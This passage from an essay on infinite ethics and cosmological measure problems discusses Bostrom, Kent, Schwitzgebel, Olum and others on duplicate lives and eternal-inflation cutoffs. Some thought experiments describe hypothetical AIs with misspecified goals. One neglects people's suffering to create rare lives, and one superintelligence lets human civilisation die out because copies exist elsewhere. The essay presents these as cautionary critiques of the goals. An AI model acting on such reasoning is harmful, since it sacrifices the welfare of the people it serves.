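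This AI would also be indifferent to suffering of a kind that already existed elsewhere, even if the ten billion people endured it. But it would go to great lengths to prevent a single mild misfortune of a kind that had never happened before.

The AI could also easily make a life rarer by giving the person a random number to memorise, and it would have more reason to do this than to hand out food. If a life has *p* = 10^−20 and the number has 15 digits, the chance of finding that life with that particular number in a given region falls to about 10^−35.

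As *N* grows without limit, e^(−*pN*) approaches zero for every kind of life with a nonzero probability *p*. In an infinite world, every possible kind of life already exists, so the presence formula gives the same value whatever the AI does.

That wouldn't make the AI passive if it had some doubt about the size of the universe. Suppose it gives probability *q* to a universe of 10^30 regions and 1 − *q* to an infinite one. The expected gain from any act is then

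*q* × (gain in the finite universe) + (1 − *q*) × 0.

Since *q* multiplies every option equally, it doesn't affect which is best. An AI that was 99.99% sure the universe was infinite would act as if it were finite. It would also give extra weight to the smallest universes it considered possible, because more kinds are missing from them. In a universe so small that no life had a duplicate, the presence formula would agree with the additive one, so the AI might behave quite normally, but this would depend on a hypothesis it thought was almost certainly false. It would also accept a bet that did enormous harm in an infinite universe in return for a tiny benefit in a small one.

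### Do two identical brains have two experiences?

Whether copies add value depends partly on whether they add experiences. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains in exactly the same conscious state. According to the thesis he calls Duplication, they produce two streams of experience that feel exactly alike, while according to Unification they produce only one.

Bostrom's main argument for Duplication starts from an infinite universe, where every possible brain state exists somewhere. If Unification were true, nobody could cause a pain or a pleasure, because that experience would exist anyway, and so it would not be wrong to torture someone. Bostrom rejects Unification because he thinks it much more plausible that we can affect what experiences there are.

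On a mailing list in 2008, Bruno called this step "not an argument, but wishful thinking". He has a point, because an unwelcome conclusion can still be true. Bostrom's partial answer is that there are clearly two brains, so the physical facts aren't puzzling, and he suggests that the difference between one experience and two consists partly in what each count implies for ethics and evidence. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks the number of experiences is a further fact about the world. Bruno himself argues that ethics survives because some histories are rarer than others, which already brings in something like a measure.

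Bostrom's argument from evidence is harder to dismiss. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will read 3.1 K by mistake, but far more will read 2.7 K if that is the true temperature, so our reading is evidence for 2.7 K. But on Unification, each exact experience occurs only once, so readings of 3.1 K are just as frequent as readings of 2.7 K. Even if there were more possible ways to experience a reading of 2.7 K, there would be just as many of them if the true temperature were 3.1 K, so our reading still wouldn't be evidence for 2.7 K.

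Unification therefore also undermines the case for an infinite universe. We take an infinite universe seriously because of measurements, many of which are of this same radiation. If such measurements aren't evidence about the universe, we have little reason to think that all those copies exist.

Unification also has odd results for individuals. Your brain might produce no experience of its own for most of your life, because other brains had already been in the same states. It might then enter a new state at 10:32 tonight, become conscious, and stop being conscious two minutes later.

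Bostrom could find only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon exchanges them piece by piece, and you never seem to move across the table. Yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there are still two brains and two streams of experience at every stage.

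It is not always clear how many copies there are. Bostrom thinks you don't get two computers running the same mind just by imagining every wire in a computer divided lengthwise, because a current blocked in one half of a wire could still flow through the other half. The second mind appears when someone slides an insulating sheet through every wire, so that each half can run on its own. Moving the halves apart afterwards doesn't add another mind. Bostrom also argues that in some cases with unreliable parts, there can be a fractional number of experiences. The additive formula can handle this, because *n*ᵢ can be 1.5 as easily as 2, but the presence formula needs a rule for how much of an experience counts as present, and any such rule looks arbitrary.

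### Is a repeated life worth less?

Even if two copies have two experiences, the second may not add as much value as the first. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) imagines Alice, a 21-year-old dying of a disease that has spared her brain. Programmers can scan it and run the rest of her life as software, in a rich simulated environment cut off from the outside world. They can run exactly the same life *N* times, or scan *N* different patients and run one life for each. Running Alice *N* times would probably be cheaper, because it takes only one scan.

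Kent distinguishes "replication futility", the view that running Alice's life many times is no better than running it once, from the weaker "replication inferiority", the view that repeating her life is less good than running the same number of different lives. Someone can accept that every run has its own experiences and still believe in replication futility, so Bostrom's arguments don't directly refute that view.

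More of the same is usually worth less because people tire of it, as they would of an eleventh orange. That reason doesn't apply to identical runs of Alice, since no one outside meets her and no run remembers the others. Kent still finds it hard to escape the intuition that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people. He would welcome an extra year of life as an emulation, but would hardly be more grateful to learn that the same year would also run on other computers. It may also be unfair to give Alice *N* lives and the other patients none.

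Kent finds a hint of the same attitude in the philosopher Derek Parfit, who considered a person dividing into two people, each with the original's memories and character. Parfit judged this about as good as ordinary survival, although the two people would live twice as many years between them. This is weak support, because Parfit was mainly arguing that dividing is not like dying.

Kent's best argument for discounting copies is about what an AI might do if copies weren't discounted. An AI that tried to create as many emulated lives as possible would find the human life that was easiest to emulate and run it everywhere. If its makers told it that identical lives have no separate value, it would probably run tiny variations on a single life, like the random numbers in the example above. Kent replies that a brief glitch in the shade of one colour can't turn a worthless copy into a life of full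 value. So if identical copies add little, nearly identical ones must add little too.

To follow this rule, the AI would need to know how similar any two lives are and how their combined value falls as they become more alike. Kent admits that this subject is contentious. Some groups of existing people might count for less because their lives resemble each other. The problem may be greater for animals, since worker ants live much the same life. If the range of possible lives is limited, any large enough population must contain some lives that are nearly the same.

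In an infinite universe, every life has infinitely many near-duplicates. A discount for copies *anywhere* would then reduce the value of every additional life to nothing, which leads back to presence-or-absence fanaticism. The AI could avoid this by counting only copies within a limited region, such as the part of the universe it can affect. It could then prefer a varied population in its own galaxies without treating those people as worthless because they have duplicates outside that region.

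In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) asks the same question about the whole cosmos. If the universe collapsed and then repeated its entire history exactly, the repetition might add no value, as much value as the first run, or some smaller amount, or it might make things worse overall. Schwitzgebel answers with the example of a goldfish that forgets everything after thirty seconds. It swims round a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, and on each identical lap it enjoys the same reeds and stones as if they were new. Stopping the fish after a thousand laps would still deprive it of something good, so repetition adds value. Schwitzgebel allows that the first time may be special and concludes that later repetitions add somewhat less.

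The goldfish example appeals partly to our concern for a fish that already exists and wants to go on swimming. If the programmers don't run Alice a second time, they take nothing from anyone. So the example gives us a good reason not to cut a repetitive life short, but a weaker reason to create copies.

Diminishing returns also don't solve the problem of infinity. Schwitzgebel thinks endless repetition has infinite value if the value added each time doesn't shrink toward zero, but then adding another copy doesn't change the total. If the added value halves each time, the total is *v* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), which never exceeds 2*v*. After a few dozen copies, another one adds almost nothing, so the AI goes back to looking for rare things.

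Some people who think that every possible person exists somewhere conclude only that we should worry less about creating new people and more about the welfare of those already here. They reason that if we decide not to have a child, we don't deprive that child of existence, because the same child is born elsewhere. But this conclusion doesn't follow if only presence or absence counts, because the people already here also have duplicates who live well and duplicates who live badly. Helping the ones we can reach matters only if it matters *how many* of these people live well, or if we give special weight to those near us.

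### Which concerns survive in an infinite universe

Some of the reasons people care about things don't depend on the size of the universe. In one of several examples from Knobe and colleagues, a woman who wants to go jogging wants to go herself, and it makes no difference to her that infinitely many people just like her are jogging or staying at home. In another, a father comforts his crying daughter. Infinitely many identical girls are crying too, but he doesn't think this makes comforting her matter less, because he cares about her in particular.

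The difficulty begins when someone cares about a total. Suppose a man gives money to a bird charity to increase the number of goldfinches in the world. If there are already infinitely many, he can't increase it. Knobe and colleagues suggest that he should ask what he really wanted. Perhaps it is enough to add some goldfinches without taking any away, or to have more of them nearby. Similarly, people who say they want to maximise total happiness may really want to cause more happiness than they prevent. If so, they need only restate their view with some technical changes.

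A concern for uniqueness, by contrast, really does depend on presence or absence. An art collector may prize a painting because nothing else in the world is like it, but this is false in an infinite universe. The collector could settle for a painting that is the only one of its kind within 10^100 parsecs, far beyond the farthest galaxy we can see.

The same goes for the survival of our civilisation. If we want it to survive because we value the people and institutions on Earth, distant duplicates make no difference. If we want it to survive so that the universe contains something like humanity, then according to Knobe and colleagues our concern rests on a false assumption, since infinitely many such civilisations will survive anyway. A superintelligence whose goal was for a flourishing human civilisation to exist somewhere could therefore regard that goal as already achieved and let ours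 die out.

Knutzen argues in *Every History* that even counting proportions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose you can help a woman called Ayumi, and that your duplicates help hers two-thirds of the time. The laws of physics determine that ratio, so your choice changes neither which histories occur nor how common they are. The result would be the same if only 95% of possible histories occurred. Your choice only determines which kind of history you are in, and Knutzen doubts that this can matter from a completely impartial point of view.

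Knutzen thinks we should still promote value "around here", which may include everything we can affect. The respect we owe other people and the love we have for some of them don't depend on the size of the universe.

However, the argument against impartial ethics is not decisive, because it relies on something like anonymity, which ignores who has which life. The world in which Ayumi gets help is better by the Pareto principle, because it is better for her and worse for nobody. Knutzen accepts that some such principle may correctly imply that we should help, but asks why an impartial agent should care what happens in this particular place. The agent can answer that Ayumi is the one it can help, and that it would help her duplicates too if it could reach them.

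The claim that your choice can't change the ratio is also questionable. Knobe and colleagues discuss a novelist deciding whether to work or watch television. By working, he raises the *expected* share of his duplicates who work, since most of them will probably choose as he does. Knobe and colleagues disregard this because they assume causal decision theory, but that assumption is more doubtful for an AI with exact copies.

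### A two-part test for measures

To prevent this collapse, a measure must meet two conditions:

1. **Value must vary with amount.** It must make a difference how common each kind of life is, and not only whether it exists.
2. **What the agent can affect must have more than zero weight.** Otherwise, no act of the agent can change the value of the world.

The second condition has a simple mathematical form. Let *A* be the part of the world that the agent can affect, and let *μ*(*A*) be its total weight. Suppose that the agent can't change the weights themselves and that the value at every place lies between a lowest value *v*_min and a highest value *v*_max. Then no act can change the value of the world by more than

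*μ*(*A*) × (*v*_max − *v*_min).

If *μ*(*A*) is zero, this limit is zero too.

A measure can easily meet the first condition and fail the second. One example is the average over more and more regions, each given the same weight. It ranks a mostly happy universe above a mostly miserable one, so amounts matter. But any finite number of regions is a vanishing fraction of infinitely many. Schwitzgebel compares giving money to a good charity with setting the money on fire to burn down the house of a neighbour with an annoying dog. The average over the infinite future is the same in both cases.

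One simple measure that meets both conditions gives numbered regions weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The weights add up to 1, a kind of life counts for more if it occurs in more regions, and every region has some weight. If every plan affects only the agent's own region, that region's weight could be extremely small without affecting which plan is best, because it multiplies the results of every plan equally.

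The disadvantage is that two equally good lives now count differently because of where they are. A measure can't give infinitely many regions the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. An agent that can affect only finitely many regions therefore has to accept unequal weights. Equal weights could meet the second condition only if the AI counted the effects of all its copies together.

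## How physicists' measures assign weights

Physicists' measures also give unequal weights to equally good lives. A physicist chooses only where to draw the cutoff, and the weights follow from how fast the universe is growing when it reaches the cutoff.

### Infinity divided by infinity

In a finite universe, one can predict an observation by counting. If A and B are two possible results of a measurement, their relative probability is

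*p*_A / *p*_B = *N*_A / *N*_B,

where *N*_A is the number of times that observers anywhere get result A. Freivogel (2011), in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, starts from this formula and points out that eternal inflation makes both numbers infinite. The ratio then has no value until we choose a cutoff. With a cutoff at time *T*, it becomes

*p*_A / *p*_B = limit of *N*_A(*T*) / *N*_B(*T*) as *T* → ∞.

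The limit exists in all the known cases, but it depends on what we mean by "time". This is the measure problem.

The choice of measure affects everyday odds as well as cosmology. In *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010) ask why we should still call winning the lottery unlikely if infinitely many people win it.

To define a time that applies in every pocket universe, physicists start with a finite patch of inflating space and imagine it full of particles that fall freely from then on. Each particle carries a clock along its path through spacetime, called its worldline, and the cutoff excludes everything that happens after the clocks read *T*. The choice of clock greatly affects the weights, but the choice of starting patch doesn't, as long as inflation can get from any vacuum (a state of empty space with its own energy and its own apparent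 laws) to any other.

However late we draw the cutoff, most of what we count is close to it, because an inflating universe grows exponentially. *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) explains that most of the volume at any time is in pockets that have only just formed. In ordinary space, by contrast, boundaries usually stop mattering when a region gets large, because the outer shell of a sphere is a smaller and smaller share of the whole as the sphere grows.

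### Proper time and the youngness paradox

The simplest clock is an ordinary one, which measures proper time, the time that passes for someone travelling with it. The proper-time cutoff stops the count when every particle's clock shows *T* seconds.

The weights follow in a few steps. Let *H* be the expansion rate of the fastest-inflating vacuum, so that lengths there grow as e^(*Ht*) and volumes as e^(3*Ht*). This vacuum soon outgrows all the others and feeds them as it decays, so the rate at which new pockets of any kind form also grows as e^(3*Ht*). Now take some event that happens at local age *τ*, meaning a time *τ* after its pocket formed. If the pocket formed at time *t*, the event happens at *t* + *τ*, and we count it only if *t* is less than *T* − *τ*. The number of such events is therefore proportional to

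∫ e^(3*Ht*) d*t* from −∞ to *T* − *τ*, which equals e^(3*HT*) e^(−3*Hτ*) / 3*H*.

The factor with *T* is the same for every kind of event, so it cancels when we take a ratio. That leaves

weight ∝ e^(−3*Hτ*).

Events later in a pocket's history count for less because fewer pockets have had time to reach that age. Similarly, in a population that has always grown exponentially, only a small share of people at any date have reached the age of eighty, even if nobody dies young. That share doesn't rise over time, because the number of births keeps growing too.

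For inflation at a typical energy, the volume grows by a factor of e about every 10^−37 seconds. An event that happens one second later in a pocket's history then has its weight divided by

e^(10^37),

a number with more than 4 × 10^36 digits. If the fastest inflation happens at the Planck scale, the exponent for one second is more than 10^43.

This produces the youngness paradox, in which almost all observers should find themselves in a pocket that is as young as possible. For example, we could be practically certain that the visible universe contains no civilisation even one second more advanced than ours. Our pocket would have to be at least a second older to contain one, and such pockets are outnumbered by a factor of e^(10^37).

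This reasoning conflicts with things we can measure, even though it offers a reason why we have never heard from aliens. The cosmic background radiation cools as the universe expands, and its temperature was about 2.9 kelvin a billion years ago, compared with 2.73 now. De Simone and colleagues calculate that observers who evolved a billion years faster than we did would have about e^(10^60) times as much room, assuming Planck-scale inflation. Unless the chance of evolving that fast is less than one in e^(10^60), nearly everyone should measure 2.9 kelvin or more. In the extreme case, most observers are "Boltzmann babies", which form by quantum fluctuation in the hot early universe and see nothing like our sky.

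The proper-time cutoff still fails if *H* is much smaller, because *H* is in the exponent. Physicists therefore treat this measure as refuted. It was the most natural choice, so its failure is a reason not to trust a measure just because it looks simple.

### Measuring time by expansion

The trouble comes from letting the fastest vacuum race ahead of the others. The scale-factor cutoff removes this advantage by using a clock that advances with expansion. If *a* is the factor by which space has stretched along a worldline, the scale-factor time is

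*t* = ln *a*,

which amounts to counting time in e-folds. Volume then grows as e^(3*t*) in every expanding region, whether it doubles in a tiny fraction of a second or in billions of years. The total volume still inflating grows very slightly more slowly than that, because some of it decays into vacua where inflation never restarts.

The earlier derivation goes through with 3 in place of 3*H*. An event that happens after space has stretched from *a*₀, when the pocket formed, to *a* has

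weight ∝ e^(−3(*t* − *t*₀)) = (*a*₀ / *a*)³.

The weight falls with the cube of the expansion. De Simone and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary dust that is spread evenly through the starting patch and thins out as space expands. The scale-factor cutoff stops the count wherever the dust's density first drops below a fixed level.

The youngness paradox almost disappears. The temperature of the background radiation is inversely proportional to *a*, so observers who measure 2.73 kelvin get (2.73/2.9)³ ≈ 0.8 times the weight of those who measure 2.9. Observers who arise a billion years later lose about a fifth of the weight, whereas the proper-time cutoff divides their weight by e^(10^60).

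The weight will keep falling. Dark energy makes up a little under 70% of the energy in the universe today, and once matter has thinned out, dark energy will stretch lengths by a factor of e about every 17.5 billion years. Volume is the cube of length, so the weight will then fall by a factor of e every 17.5/3 ≈ 6 billion years. The remaining matter makes the expansion a little faster at present, so the first factor of e takes only about 5 billion years. An event a trillion years from now has roughly 10^−74 of the weight of an event today.

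This measure can also be stated locally, without a clock for the whole universe. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2008) show in *Properties of the scale factor measure* that, wherever space is expanding, the measure gives the same results as following a single worldline that starts in the longest-lived vacuum and counting the events within a fixed volume around it. Physicists call this local version the fat geodesic. In it, the weight falls with the cube of *a* because fewer and fewer galaxies remain inside the fixed volume as space expands.

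The main evidence for the scale-factor cutoff is that it predicts the cosmological constant well. This constant is the energy of empty space and the simplest explanation of dark energy, and it is about 120 orders of magnitude smaller than physicists would naturally expect. In 1987 Steven Weinberg argued that if it varies from place to place, observers can exist only where it is small enough for galaxies to form. But galaxies could still form if it were many times larger than the observed value. The scale-factor cutoff narrows the range, because a larger constant makes space expand faster, so a region reaches the cutoff before many observers have evolved. De Simone and colleagues find that the cutoff strongly suppresses values more than about ten times the observed one, and that the observed value fits their distribution well.

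Linde and Noorbala (2010), in *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation*, point out that this success depends on the exact choice of clock. They consider a family of clocks labeled by a number *β*, for which a region expanding at rate *H* grows as e^(3*H*^*β* *t*). Proper time has *β* = 1 and scale-factor time has *β* = 0. Any positive *β* brings back the youngness paradox, and any negative *β* puts most life in cold, empty space. Only *β* = 0 avoids both problems. One could take this as a sign that *β* = 0 is special, or object that physics shouldn't depend so sharply on how we label time.

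### The problem inside galaxies

There is a more practical difficulty. Space isn't expanding inside the Milky Way, so it is unclear what the scale-factor clock should show here.

When matter collapses into a galaxy, nearby worldlines converge and cross. Scale-factor time, as defined above, decreases as they converge, and after they cross, several worldlines with different times pass through the same point. De Simone and colleagues propose counting an event if it lies on *any* worldline that has not yet reached the cutoff. If a worldline never reaches the cutoff, every event on it counts.

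In their 2008 paper, Bousso and colleagues find that this rule gives each observation in a galaxy the weight it would have had if it had been made when the first small clumps of matter that later merged into the galaxy began to collapse. The time when structures first form, rather than the time when observers live, then sets the predicted cosmological constant, which comes out up to 5,000 times too large. The good fit that De Simone and colleagues found depends on ignoring the collapse of matter into galaxies.

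The choice also affects how much weight the future has. If we use the average expansion of the universe, the weight of events on Earth falls by a factor of e about every 6 billion years. If we apply the rule for collapsed regions literally, events inside the galaxy keep the weight they had when collapse began, regardless of the expansion outside. The fat geodesic measure gives a similar result for a worldline that ends up in a galaxy, because the stars around it don't drift away. Freivogel thinks it is wrong for a cosmic measure to depend on how particles move in our galaxy.

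### The causal patch

The causal patch avoids this problem by not using a clock. It counts only events that could ever send a signal to one worldline, however long that worldline lasts. A closely related version, the causal diamond, also requires that the worldline could have sent a signal to the event. For our purposes the two are equivalent.

The idea comes from black holes. If the information in a collapsing star eventually comes out as radiation, then a description that includes both the inside and the outside of the black hole contains the same information twice, which quantum mechanics forbids. Many physicists concluded that we should describe only what a single observer could access. The same restriction removes the infinities of eternal inflation, because they mostly come from regions that can never communicate with one another.

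For a single worldline, an event is either in the patch or not. To get weights, we start many worldlines spread evenly through the young pocket and ask what share of them have a given event in their patch. That share is the event's weight. If we let *χ* stand for distance on a grid that stretches with space, light that sets out at time *τ* can cover at most

*χ*(*τ*) = ∫ d*τ*′ / *a*(*τ*′) from *τ* to ∞.

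The event is in the patch of every worldline within that distance, so

weight ∝ *χ*(*τ*)³.

Because expansion is accelerating, *χ*(*τ*) is finite and keeps shrinking. Once dark energy dominates, *χ*(*τ*) shrinks in proportion to 1/*a*, so the weight falls as 1/*a*³, as it does under the scale-factor cutoff.

This holds for matter that drifts alone through space, such as a probe far from any galaxy. For matter bound together by gravity, the share eventually stops falling. The worldlines of the other stars in our galaxy never move out of range, because the galaxy doesn't expand. As the horizon closes in, the share falls only until the worldlines that still have an event on Earth in their patch are those that end up in our own group of galaxies.

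By a rough estimate, the weight stops falling after about 130 billion years. If our group has a mass of about four trillion suns, its matter came from a region with about one five-billionth of the volume now inside the horizon, so the weight can fall by a factor of about five billion, or e^22. It then stays level as long as the group holds together and our vacuum doesn't decay.

The table gives the weights of future events relative to an event today. It uses a growth time of 10^−37 seconds for proper time and the average expansion for the scale-factor cutoff.

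| | One second from now | A billion years from now | A trillion years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper time | e^(−10^37) | e^(−3 × 10^53) | e^(−3 × 10^56) |
| Scale factor | 1 | 0.8 | 10^−74 |
| Causal patch, drifting matter | 1 | 0.8 | 10^−74 |
| Causal patch, matter bound to our group | 1 | 0.8 | 2 × 10^−10 |

The scale factor and causal patch measures assign similar weights to the next billion years, but their weights for a civilisation that stays in its own galaxies for a trillion years differ by a factor of more than 10^60.

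Like the scale-factor cutoff, the causal patch predicts a cosmological constant close to the one we observe. A larger constant would push matter out of the patch before observers could evolve. In 2008 Bousso and colleagues called the causal diamond the most successful proposal so far.

The causal patch measure's results depend on which vacuum the worldlines start in, which the measure doesn't specify. If a worldline enters a vacuum with exactly zero energy, its patch can be infinite, so the measure has to exclude such worldlines. Freivogel worries that both the causal patch and scale factor measures tend to predict a negative cosmological constant, while the observed one is positive.

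A cutoff based on "light-cone time" partly answers the question of where to start. An event's light-cone time is *t* = −(1/3) ln *ε*, where *ε* is the fraction of all the original worldlines that a flash of light from the event would ever reach. A cutoff at a fixed light-cone time is equivalent to the causal patch with worldlines that start in the longest-lived vacuum. The two are related because a worldline's patch contains an event exactly when light from the event can reach the worldline. Physicists found it encouraging that two such different procedures agree. Alexander Vilenkin objects that light-cone time makes an event's date depend on what happens after the event, because later expansion affects how far the light gets.

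### Two ways to do without a common clock

Linde and others tried to repair the proper-time cutoff instead of replacing it. Different kinds of region reach steady exponential growth at different times, and the proper-time cutoff gives enormously less weight to a kind of pocket that takes a little longer to appear. Their stationary measure compares the kinds by starting the count for each when its own steady growth begins. To compare star formation in two kinds of pocket, for example, we would start counting in each when its stars begin to form.

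Linde and Noorbala tested this measure against three others in a simple model where they could switch eternal inflation on and off. An energy field starts at the top of a hill and is equally likely to go left or right, but inflation lasts longer on one side. In the eternal version, the field must first tunnel through a barrier; without the barrier, inflation soon ends everywhere. One would hope that both versions give similar predictions about the two sides, since what happens after the field leaves the top is nearly the same. Only the stationary measure always gave similar predictions. The predictions of the proper-time and scale-factor cutoffs changed abruptly between versions, and those of the causal diamond stayed close only if the later stage of inflation lasted long enough.

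Linde and Noorbala don't think a jump is fatal, but they admit that the stationary measure has a weakness. It gives more weight to regions where the last stage of inflation lasted longer and produced more volume. The settings that prolong inflation also affect how lumpy the early universe is, so the measure may predict extremely large or extremely small lumps, and we see neither. Several older measures, which first weight the pockets and then average within each one, have the same problem.

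Khoury and Wong (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation*, reject counting altogether. They treat a worldline as a random walk from one vacuum to another. If *f*ⱼ(*t*) is the probability of being in vacuum *j* at time *t*, and *κ*ᵢⱼ is the rate of jumping from *j* to *i*, then the probability that we live in vacuum *i* is

*P*(*i*) ∝ Σⱼ *κ*ᵢⱼ ∫ *f*ⱼ(*t*) *ρ*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *ρ*(*t*) is our prior belief about how long inflation had been going on when our pocket formed. The calculation also needs a prior belief about which vacuum came first, and it assigns every vacuum the same probability.

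Khoury and Wong consider two choices for *ρ*. If we have no idea when our pocket formed, every time should be equally likely. If we think we are more likely to be where there is more volume, *ρ* should grow exponentially with time, which implies that our pocket formed extremely late. They then ask which choice better predicts the universe we see. Under what they consider general and plausible assumptions about the jump rates, the evidence overwhelmingly favours treating all times as equally likely. We would then live relatively early in the history of eternal inflation, in a vacuum that is easy to reach from many others.

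This makes the assumptions explicit, so evidence can count for or against them. But it compares only two assumptions, and a third might do better than both. Khoury and Wong also lump together everything in a pocket's history until dark energy takes over, and deliberately ignore where observers are. Their formula indicates which vacuum to expect but, unlike the cutoffs, provides no weights for comparing a life today with a life a trillion years from now.

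### Olum's two axioms

So far the objections have been about particular measures. Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, asks whether *any* measure could behave like ordinary probability, and proposes two axioms that it should obey:

1. If time passes and you learn nothing new, your probabilities should stay the same.
2. If two observers who can't be told apart meet, they should agree on the chance of anything they could both observe.

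The first axiom needs a restriction, because being alive can itself be new information. Suppose you are about to have heart surgery, and your problem is equally likely to be minor or one you would probably not survive. If you wake up afterwards, you should think the problem was probably minor. Olum therefore applies the axiom only when nobody could have died or come into existence in the meantime.

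Suppose a machine makes three people every hour, forever. In each trio, one person has a blue card in a pocket and the other two have red cards, but none of them has looked. The trio shares a three-bedroom apartment and can talk to one another, and all three know that exactly one of them has the blue card. By the second axiom, each should assign probability 1/3 to having it.

Everyone then goes back to their bedroom and the doors close. The machine silently rearranges the bedrooms into apartments for two, each with one blue and one red card. Every trio has twice as many red cards as blue ones, but the supply of both is infinite, so the machine can use the same trick that turned a mostly happy street into a mostly unhappy one. It matches the two people with red cards from hour *N* with the people who have blue cards from hours 2*N* − 1 and 2*N*, and nobody is left over. Time runs more slowly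 for those who have to wait for a partner, so everybody's clock shows half an hour when the doors open.

When the doors open, each person meets one other, and both know that exactly one of them has a blue card. The second axiom implies that the probability should now be 1/2. But everyone knew in advance what would happen, so nobody has learned anything, and nobody has died or been born since the doors closed. The first axiom therefore implies that the probability should still be 1/3, so no measure can satisfy both axioms.

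A cutoff doesn't avoid the contradiction. If we count everyone whose partner exists before time *T*, the probability changes from 1/3 to 1/2 for no reason. If we count everyone who was made before *T*, the probability stays at 1/3, but some of the people we count are talking to people we don't count.

Real eternal inflation differs from this machine, but Olum finds that the differences do little to avoid the contradiction. A machine whose output doubles every hour leads to the same contradiction. In some simple cases, measures can satisfy both axioms by averaging over each whole pocket without cutting anyone's life short. But these are the older measures that predict extreme lumpiness, and because they count each pocket's entire empty future, Boltzmann brains dominate them. They also work only if every part of a pocket is alike, which collisions between pockets prevent.

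Olum shows that an otherwise acceptable measure must violate one of the axioms. A cutoff can still make good predictions, but it must violate an axiom too, so we can't always treat its weights as ordinary probabilities.

### Could time end?

Bousso and colleagues conclude from the same difficulty that time could end. Suppose everyone looks at a watch at one o'clock and again at two. Some people see one o'clock before the cutoff and two o'clock after it, so we count fewer sightings of two o'clock than of one.

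Moving the cutoff later doesn't fix this, because growth is exponential. If the number of people grows as e^(*γt*) and the time between the two sightings is Δ*t*, the share of people whom the cutoff interrupts is

1 − e^(−*γ*Δ*t*),

which doesn't depend on when the cutoff falls. If we take the counts seriously as probabilities, there is some chance that a person who sees one o'clock will never see two o'clock. Bousso and colleagues conclude that time itself can end for that person.

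The chance equals the fall in weight described above. Under the causal patch, the weight of an event like those around us halves in 3.7 billion years, so there is a 50% chance that time will end for us within that time. Under the scale-factor cutoff, the weight halves in 3.3 billion years. Both figures treat us as drifting with the average expansion and ignore that we live in a galaxy. Under the proper-time cutoff, we should have expected time to end within the last second, which is another form of the youngness paradox.

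The obvious reply is that the cutoff is only a device for counting. If we count everyone born on Earth up to today, many of them will still be alive, but we don't conclude that their lives end today. Bousso and colleagues answer that today's date selects a sample from a finite group that exists anyway, so we can check the sample against the whole. In eternal inflation, the cutoff defines the group. Without it there are no shares to compare, so we have nothing to check the sample against.

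They also use a puzzle that Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin discovered. You toss a fair coin and go to sleep. An alarm wakes you after a short nap if the coin lands one way and after a very long one if it lands the other. When you wake up, how likely is it that you took the short nap? The fair coin suggests 50%, but most of the people who wake up before the cutoff took the short nap, because many long sleepers are still asleep at the cutoff. This makes sense if time can end, because some long sleepers then never wake up, so waking is evidence of a short nap, as in the example of the heart patient.

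In *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, Guth and Vanchurin (2011) interpret their puzzle differently. They argue that time can go on forever and that probabilities are the limits that the cutoff yields. These limits obey the usual mathematical rules but have a peculiar feature called time-delay bias. If one result of an experiment takes longer to report than another, people who receive reports will mostly receive the quick one. On this view, everyone who goes to sleep will wake up, and it is still right to bet, after waking, that the nap was short.

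Olum objects that this requires people to change their minds for no reason. Suppose you are 99% sure that your front door is unlocked and your back door is locked, but you know that in ten seconds you will be 99% sure of the opposite, although nobody will touch the doors. A tiger appears, and you need to escape through one of the doors, each ten seconds away. Neither choice makes sense, because you now believe the back door is locked, and by the time you reached the front door you would believe that it was locked.

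But Olum isn't persuaded that time ends either. It is strange to introduce a cutoff because the universe is infinite and then treat it as a physical edge that makes the universe finite. Bousso and colleagues claim only that their conclusion follows if the universe inflates eternally, a purely geometric cutoff gives the right probabilities, and probabilities are relative frequencies. Since they know of no test that would warn us of the end in advance, anyone who finds the conclusion incredible can reject one of those premises. The geometric cutoff is the natural one to reject, because it has much less independent support than the other two. Even Freivogel, who helped write the paper, later wrote that it seems wrong to predict the end of time without a physical mechanism.

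The dispute affects what the falling weights mean. Bousso and colleagues hold that an event 3.7 billion years from now has half the weight of one today because there is only a 50% chance that it will happen to us. Guth and Vanchurin's calculations give it the same weight, but they hold that it is certain to happen if nothing ordinary prevents it. An AI that used these weights to plan would need to know which view is right.

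### Where agreement stands in 2026

In 2011, Freivogel thought the field had narrowed to two proposals, the scale-factor cutoff and the causal patch, each with equivalent forms, and expected that new results might soon rule out both. Fifteen years later, physicists have not settled on either. *Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) presents the puzzle of the sleepers as an argument against every geometric cutoff. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) still lists the measure problem and the youngness paradox among the open questions about inflation, and *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) describes the measure problem as one that comes with using a multiverse to explain the cosmological constant.

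Tomberg and Dimopoulos are somewhat more hopeful. They agree that nobody has fully solved the problem, but think that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. That may be true for the models they study, in which every region ends up in the same vacuum. The scale factor and causal patch measures also roughly agree about what we should see today, but not about the far future of a galaxy.

Physicists widely agree that the proper-time cutoff is wrong, and that a good measure must not give a region more weight merely because it inflates faster. Beyond that, they have no deeper theory that determines which measure is right. String theory has an exact description of some universes whose empty space has negative energy, but not of a universe like ours, where that energy is positive and inflation may never end.

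## Boltzmann brains as a test of measures

A Boltzmann brain is a brain or other observer that forms by random fluctuation instead of evolution and has false memories. Space may go on producing such brains long after the last star has died. Nearly all of those that lasted long enough to observe their surroundings would see an empty universe. We see stars and galaxies, so physicists distrust any measure that gives almost all the weight to Boltzmann brains.

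### How empty space could make a brain

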